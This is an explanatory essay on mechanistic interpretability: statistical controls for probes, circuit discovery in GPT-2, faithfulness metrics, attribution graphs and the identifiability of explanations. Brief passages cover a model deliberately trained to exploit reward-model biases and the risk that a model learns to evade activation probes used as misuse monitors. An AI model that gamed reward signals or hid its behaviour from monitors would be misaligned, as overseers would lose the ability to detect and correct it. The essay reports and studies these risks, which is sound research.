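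*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this kind of check on language models. A version of BERT, an early language model, was given entirely random weights and then processed 300 film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with review sentiment at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe probably succeeded because even a random network gives each word its own vector. The average over a review therefore still contains information about which words the review used, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review.

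A fairer test therefore compares the trained network with random versions of itself. A researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 copies did at least as well as the trained network, the p-value would be $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

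In three experiments with 100 random copies each, this test made familiar findings look much weaker. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third experiment tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from their names using a small model, Pythia-160m. The model's word embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation before any layer processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than random ones. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

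If the test fails, we can't use this probe to distinguish between what BERT learned to compute and what was already available in the words. Trained BERT may still contain information about sentiment.

The problem extends beyond probes. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and others in which causal methods found explanations for random networks. Causal methods can produce such explanations because a random network still turns inputs into outputs, and changing its parts changes the result. Researchers can measure the effect of a particular patch, but it is a further claim that the behaviour arises only in the patched part, and that claim can be false when several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

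The paper recommends stating exactly which behaviour and inputs a claim covers, reporting uncertainty, and comparing results with suitable controls. Besides full randomisation, researchers can randomise a few layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy, each of which tests a different alternative explanation. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

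Asiaee supplies a way to calculate how many tests a claim about average effects needs. For a score between 0 and 1, a margin of error $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen tests. To estimate the average share of behaviour that a patch restores to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 738. She has to fix the number beforehand. If she keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, she needs the wider intervals that Asiaee also provides.

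A claim about one forward pass doesn't need a sample, because rerunning the pass gives an exact result. But a researcher who tries thousands of changes and reports only the one that flipped the answer may have found a fragile coincidence. Control patches and slightly reworded prompts can help her tell whether the part of the model she changed has a systematic effect.

### When observation is enough

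Some uses of activations, such as detecting attempts to use a model for hacking, don't require a causal finding. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully complement text-only classifiers. Joshi and colleagues single out this paper for claiming no more than its evidence supports, because it describes how well the probes detect misuse and doesn't say that the model "encodes" misuse.

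"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because the purpose of such work is to find hypotheses.

A probe used as an alarm works only while its signal stays correlated with the behaviour, and that correlation may not last if the signal is only a by-product. The Gemini work found that probes are still less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes would transfer to other deployed systems and whether they would detect a model trying to evade them. Evasion could become a bigger problem if developers used the probe's scores in training, since a model might then learn to avoid the signal while continuing the behaviour.

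## What a circuit is and how much of a decision it covers

A patching experiment might show that one attention head contributed to a loan model's rejection of an applicant, but fifty other heads could have contributed too. Anyone who explains a decision with a circuit therefore has to show how much of the computation the circuit covers. Researchers usually test this by disabling everything outside the circuit and comparing the output with the full model's.

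### How researchers find a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a task and pairs of contrasting prompts. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The contrasting prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names, so nothing in them favoured one name over another. The researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

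The researcher then treats the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. She scores each node or edge by patching in its activation from the contrasting prompt and measuring how much the logit difference changes. Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives.

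Patching edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the output is to each activation:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what part $i$ sends to part $j$, and $F$ is the logit difference. If $F$ rises by 2 for each unit of an activation, and that activation differs by 0.5 units between the two prompts, the estimated effect is 1. The estimate assumes that $F$ changes linearly with the activation, so it can be badly wrong where the true effect levels off. A popular refinement takes the slope at several points between the two prompts.

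The next step is to prune the edges, most simply by keeping only those with the highest scores. Another method is to work backwards from the output, removing each edge if doing so changes the result by less than some threshold. Researchers can also train a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that masks usually give the sparsest circuits, but that the result can depend on chance and training settings.

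### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes by tracing back from the output. Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position in the residual stream. A pair of induction heads, helped by heads in earlier layers, supplies the same information by another route. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, John) pass this information to the queries of the name mover heads, which makes them attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

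Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Induction heads are known for predicting the next token of a repeated sequence, but here they help to indicate where a name first appeared. Someone who had identified these heads and assumed their usual function would have misdescribed the circuit.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, and the team added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name mover heads". They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

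### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the prompts with three names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference that remains when only circuit $C$ runs normally, and $F(M)$ the figure for the whole model. The circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so people usually say that the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. In terms of probability, "Mary" went from about 35 times as likely as "John" to about 22 times.

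A faithful circuit can leave out a second mechanism. Suppose a loan model has two separate routes to a rejection, one for high debts and one for missed payments, and either is enough. For an applicant with both problems, a circuit containing only the debt route would be perfectly faithful. If she relied on this explanation and paid off her debts, the model would reject her again for her missed payments.

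The test of completeness is meant to catch such cases. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, which means that the circuit and the full model should respond alike when they lose the same parts. If $K$ is the whole debt route, the circuit has nothing left while the model still rejects the applicant, so the gap is large.

A circuit also shouldn't contain parts that do nothing. It is minimal if, for every part $v$, there is some set $K$ of other parts for which

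$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first matters because a spare part may have no effect until the parts it can replace are gone.

The GPT-2 circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Its results on completeness were mixed. There are too many sets $K$ to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect they were trying to explain. These sets mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation.

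A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone would not have justified the larger one. Removing heads at random easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

The circuit also explains only part of how GPT-2 completes the sentence. It helps to explain why the model ranked "Mary" above "John", but not why it ranked "Mary" above "the". Replacing a head's output with its average preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so much of the rest went to other words. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks running throughout, and the model could not do the task without the blocks after the first layer.

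Within those limits, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

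### Why 87% is not a fixed quantity

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace the missing activations with, and at which tokens to do so. They compared seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

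Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave the same circuit a much higher score. Its median was well over 100%, meaning that it gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Replacing the ablated activations with ones from another prompt, rather than with averages, lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mentioned the two names in one order than in the other.

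The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first would give their circuit a substantially higher score.

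Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences. A score of 87% therefore doesn't mean that the circuit accounts for 87% of the model's choice of "Mary" in any particular sentence.

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from using circuits to answer different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly because its weights come directly from a written program. It computes what share of the characters so far are x's. The model uses one edge only for each token's position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the positions and makes the answer wrong, but copying in its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in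 every prompt. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under the first test. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation the algorithms used.

Researchers can reasonably choose a test to suit the question. A researcher can set activations to zero to find out how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, but replacing them with averages is better for finding out how it chooses between two names. A faithfulness score means little, though, unless she also reports what she put in place of the missing parts.

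### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods of finding circuits. It has four tasks: picking the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Faithfulness is a ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

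where $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated, so 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark has each method produce circuits $C_k$ containing different shares $k$ of the model's edges. It then measures the average distance from a perfect match:

$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

A second score rewards methods for finding only the parts that help the model get the right answer. The first score also counts parts that push the model towards the wrong answer, and an explanation of the model's actual behaviour has to include them.

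The largest model tested was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Llama 3.1's accuracy | Distance, best method | Distance, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 96% (addition), 88% (subtraction) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Colours of objects | 92% | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, easy | 93% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, hard | 79% | 0.18 | 0.74 |

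The methods clearly find something real, and they do worse on harder questions. But a method can get a near-perfect score without finding a good circuit small enough for a person to read, because the score gives such circuits little weight. If every circuit with up to 1% of the model's edges failed completely, the distance would rise by only about 0.01, while half of the range of circuit sizes covers circuits with more than half of the edges.

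Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to pick names using a circuit they had specified in advance. Given a random edge from that circuit and a random edge from outside it, the best method ranks the true edge higher about 81% of the time. That is much better than chance, but a researcher using this method would still include wrong edges or leave out right ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that participants improved on the benchmark's results by combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable.

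Finding the important edges doesn't establish what they compute, and a separate part of the benchmark tests claims about that. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features represent whether to carry a one. She runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those features' values with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If she is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer of Llama 3.1, the most successful method predicted the result 65% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better overall than ordinary neurons. This part of the benchmark leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong, although a bank would often want those decisions explained.

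### Building an attribution graph

A circuit for a task describes what a model does on average over many prompts. An attribution graph comes closer to explaining a single decision because it describes what the model does on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs as follows.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the block at layer $\ell$ is

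$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where the matrices $W$ hold the features' output directions. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many features active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. (The test left out easy prompts and those the original got wrong.)

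Ameisen and colleagues adapt the replacement to the prompt they want to explain, so that it matches the original more closely. They fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values the original model computed, and add error terms equal to the difference between each block's true output and the imitation. The adapted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms guarantee the match.

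With attention fixed, features influence one another in a simple way. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the strength of $s$ multiplied by the weight that connects them. Everything that feeds into a feature adds up to its input. If "Texas" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes "Austin", "capital" contributes 2 and an error term contributes −1 (invented figures), the total is 4. An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trail stops there.

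The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps only those with the most influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, heavier pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. The smaller graph accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes, down from 87%. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) objects to this kind of simplification. It argues that people have to impose abstractions to make a surrogate for a model readable, and can then mistake these abstractions for the model's own concepts. This is a real risk when a researcher decides which features belong together. The risk is smaller if she fixes the groups in advance and can use them to predict correctly how the original model will respond to an intervention,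 which is the last step of the method.

Such checks give the graphs moderate support. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. After one layer, changing a feature had similar effects in the adapted replacement model and the original model, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

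### Capitals, sums and rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", as would be expected if the model had memorised the connection.

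Inhibiting the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led it to name something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that if the model had represented the state as California, it would have named California's capital. The test doesn't show how much the direct route normally contributes.

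For 36 + 59, the graph again shows parallel routes. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the conversational version of the question and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

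The mismatch is good evidence that the written account leaves out how the model got 95, but the graph is also incomplete. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The final-digit features also work outside arithmetic problems. One is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. The model seems to get the year by adding the volume number to 1959, and swapping in a feature for 9 + 9 changed its prediction to 1998. An explanation that covers both arithmetic problems and citations is more informative than one that fits a single sum.

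A graph can also show a choice the model made several words earlier. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The graph linked this word to "rabbit" features that were active before the line began. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted different planned words in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some plans.

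A successful intervention can also make one route look more important than it is. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features related to these biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed that the route through them was weak and that features for ordinary cooking ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly. Testing only the bias features would have missed most of what produced the answer.

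### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues subjectively estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is the largest gap. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. For induction, where the attention pattern is most of the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs explain less than earlier methods did.

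Error terms can be just as damaging. The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal because error terms accounted for almost all the computation on the scrambled words. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher must already suspect that these features matter and then find out why they were off.

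### Larger models and sparser ones

In May 2025 Anthropic released tools that let other researchers make attribution graphs for popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Barez and colleagues describe another method, from 2026, that adapts attribution patching to single prompts, including complex questions from users, and finds sparse circuits among the original model's parts. This method avoids using a transcoder, which imitates the model imperfectly, but the parts it finds are mostly attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are harder to label.

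Much of the detailed work still uses small models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the task of picking a name, partly because the model gets some prompts wrong and previous work had described the circuit.

In November 2025 OpenAI published a different approach, training a model with most of its weights set to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are smaller and easier to check in full. But these circuits belong to the specially trained model, so they don't by themselves explain a decision by an ordinary model that a bank already uses.

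Circuits still explain only part of what large models do. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They cite no study for this range, and such percentages depend on how the ablation is done. If the range is roughly right, researchers can often identify a main route to an output but miss backup routes and how the model handles unusual cases.

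A main route may be enough to explain why a model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento". But an engineer who has to guarantee that a loan model ignores religion must show that no route leads from religion to the decision, and a partial circuit can't show that. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits. Their method sometimes exposes worrying reasoning, but finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that they missed it.

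## Whether a decision has one correct circuit

Two teams could study the same loan rejection, each find a circuit that reproduces it, and disagree about what the model did. If both circuits pass the same tests, the tests give neither team a reason to prefer its own. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. Researchers rarely say they are assuming this about their circuits, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that many write of "the circuit" for a task, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of how GPT-2 picks a name.

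### Two circuits that agree on every input

A small invented network shows how this can happen. A bank uses it to flag inconsistent applications. Input $A$ is 1 if the applicant reports a job and 0 if she doesn't, and input $B$ is 1 if she encloses a payslip and 0 if she doesn't. The network should flag the application if exactly one of the inputs is 1, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). It has one pair of neurons that counts the inputs and another that compares them:

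$$\text{count} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1), \qquad \text{compare} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A).$$

The network adds the two results and flags the application if the total is above 0.5.

| $A$ | $B$ | Counting pair | Comparing pair | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
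| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The bank uses only the inputs in the first four rows, and on these either pair alone flags the right applications. A researcher looking for a small circuit that makes no errors could therefore report either one. She would explain a flag as "exactly one item is present" if she reported the counting pair, or "the two items don't match" if she reported the comparing pair. These explanations are equivalent when both inputs are 0 or 1, but not when an input falls in between. If the bank starts to enter 0.5 for a part-time job and 0.5 for an incomplete payslip, the counting pair flags an applicant with both, but the comparing pair doesn't. In the last row, the network flags an application that neither pair would flag alone.

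Both circuits are real here, so it would be a mistake to call either one the only circuit. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would reveal this mistake, because the whole network still gives the right answers without its counting neurons.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR). It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit in it. They compared two strategies that researchers also use on large models. In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out.

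For the circuit-first strategy, they listed every possible circuit, ran each as a separate network, and kept the 85 that never gave a wrong answer. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with each neuron's activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a single tiny network.

For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two logical formulas for exclusive or and tried assigning the intermediate steps of each formula to every set of neurons. An assignment passed if changing a step in the formula always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. In total, 159 assignments passed, including some for each formula.

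As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The algorithm-first strategy finds fewer explanations partly because its test is stricter, and an explanation has to match the network under intervention as well as on ordinary inputs. But using it on a large model depends on someone thinking of the right algorithm to test, and Méloux and colleagues note that nobody has a systematic way to choose candidates.

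These counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are. For one network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four fitted. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same neurons and only swaps the meanings of on and off. The other two add a redundant step. The only remaining difference is which of two neurons represents "at least one".

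Some of the circuit-first readings differ only in cases that never occur without intervention. In one circuit, first-layer neuron A is on unless both inputs are 1, and first-layer neuron B is on only if both inputs are 0. A later neuron can be read as computing A OR B or as copying A. These readings disagree only if B is on while A is off, which no input can produce. A researcher could force that combination by intervening, so her choice of reading would affect what she expected to happen.

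It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations for networks trained on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which learns a huge number of tasks, might also have fewer. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux co-wrote, lists this lack of identifiability as one reason why interpretability findings are often false or vary so much between studies.

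### Matching interventions

The theory behind the algorithm-first strategy is causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, so that matching interventions have matching results:

$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i) = \text{algorithm after the matching intervention}.$$

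*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires researchers to divide the network into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for anything left over.

Suppose a researcher claims that the bank's small network computes OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), and flags an application if OR is true and AND is false. She thinks the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ represents OR. To test this, she runs the network on a base input but gives that neuron the value it has on a source input, then makes the same swap for OR in her proposed algorithm. Suppose the base applicant has a job but no payslip, and the source applicant has neither. The swap makes OR false, so the algorithm doesn't flag the application. In the network,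 the counting pair now gives 0, but the comparing pair still gives 1, so the network flags it.

The usual score is the share of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$ for which the two outputs agree, known as interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{algorithm}(b,s) = \text{network}(b,s)\big],$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. In this example, they agree for 14 of 16 pairs, or 87.5%. Without the comparing neurons, they would agree for all 16. The test therefore detects a second mechanism that the network's ordinary outputs hide.

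### Mappings that can match anything

In a large model, a variable rarely corresponds to one neuron, so researchers express a layer's activations in new coordinates, then swap the values of one or more of them. A popular method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the coordinates until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. It normally allows only rotations, which change the axes but preserve the distances between activations. This builds in the assumption that a network represents variables as directions or flat subspaces.

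Causal abstraction doesn't require the assumption that networks encode information linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this assumption, any network that performs a task can be mapped onto any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output can be produced by some activation at each layer. The mapping can then work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so for every swap of values between inputs, the mapping can supply an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

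Their experiments also matched algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. For the task of picking the right name, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping between the algorithm and the network, language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. An untrained model has no method for picking names, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

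Researchers who allow only linear mappings could miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly, but if they allow any mapping, a perfect match shows nothing. Sutter and colleagues discuss several restrictions, such as using only linear mappings when there is reason to think that the variable is represented linearly. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. That makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Another option is to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, but researchers tried this with probes and never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

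Testing on new cases seems more useful, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how networks represent things. The flexible mapping performed badly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. This check can expose a mapping that has memorised its examples, but a mapping that passes could still be wrong.

The restriction to linear mappings may have made little practical difference so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found clearly non-linear "onion" representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The same paper cites neuroscientists who worry that even linear mappings are too permissive.

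Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give good reason for that worry in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose, using invented figures, that the gender neuron has a value of −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while the verb direction has a value of −1 for both, and the model writes "are" when the verb value is above zero. A researcher takes the activations for "the man" and replaces their component along a line halfway between the two directions with the one for "the woman". This adds 3, half of the gender difference of 6, to the verb value, which rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The subject's gender now seems to control the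 verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

In the imagined case, anyone could spot the error from the model's normal output, since it writes "is" after both nouns. A false account of how the model produces its actual behavior would be harder to spot. Sutter and colleagues found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that an explanation must match the network under intervention, but that a match isn't enough to establish the explanation.

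Researchers had already argued about a similar illusion. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention can activate a pathway that is normally dormant, making part of the model look like the mechanism when it isn't. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals. For someone who wants to know why a model rejected a particular applicant, Makelov's objection matters more, because a dormant pathway played no part in that rejection.

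### Neurons or learned features

Rival circuits also arise because researchers divide models into parts in different ways. Those who accept the superposition hypothesis think a model's real features overlap across many neurons, so they train sparse autoencoders to separate them. The features they find depend on choices such as dictionary size. Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing in some practical tests. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

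In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on the original studies of the classifier InceptionV1, argued that researchers in the field had misread their own evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks that the classifier's neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. He also reinterprets the circuit that seemed to hide a car signal among dog neurons, because he found no later neurons that recover the signal. When he retrained the classifier with modern improvements to its design but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

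Cammarata's claim about language models rests on preliminary audits. For Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would have called the neuron polysemantic. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and what he regards as a single job.

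Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more systematically in a study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, published in November. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating it.

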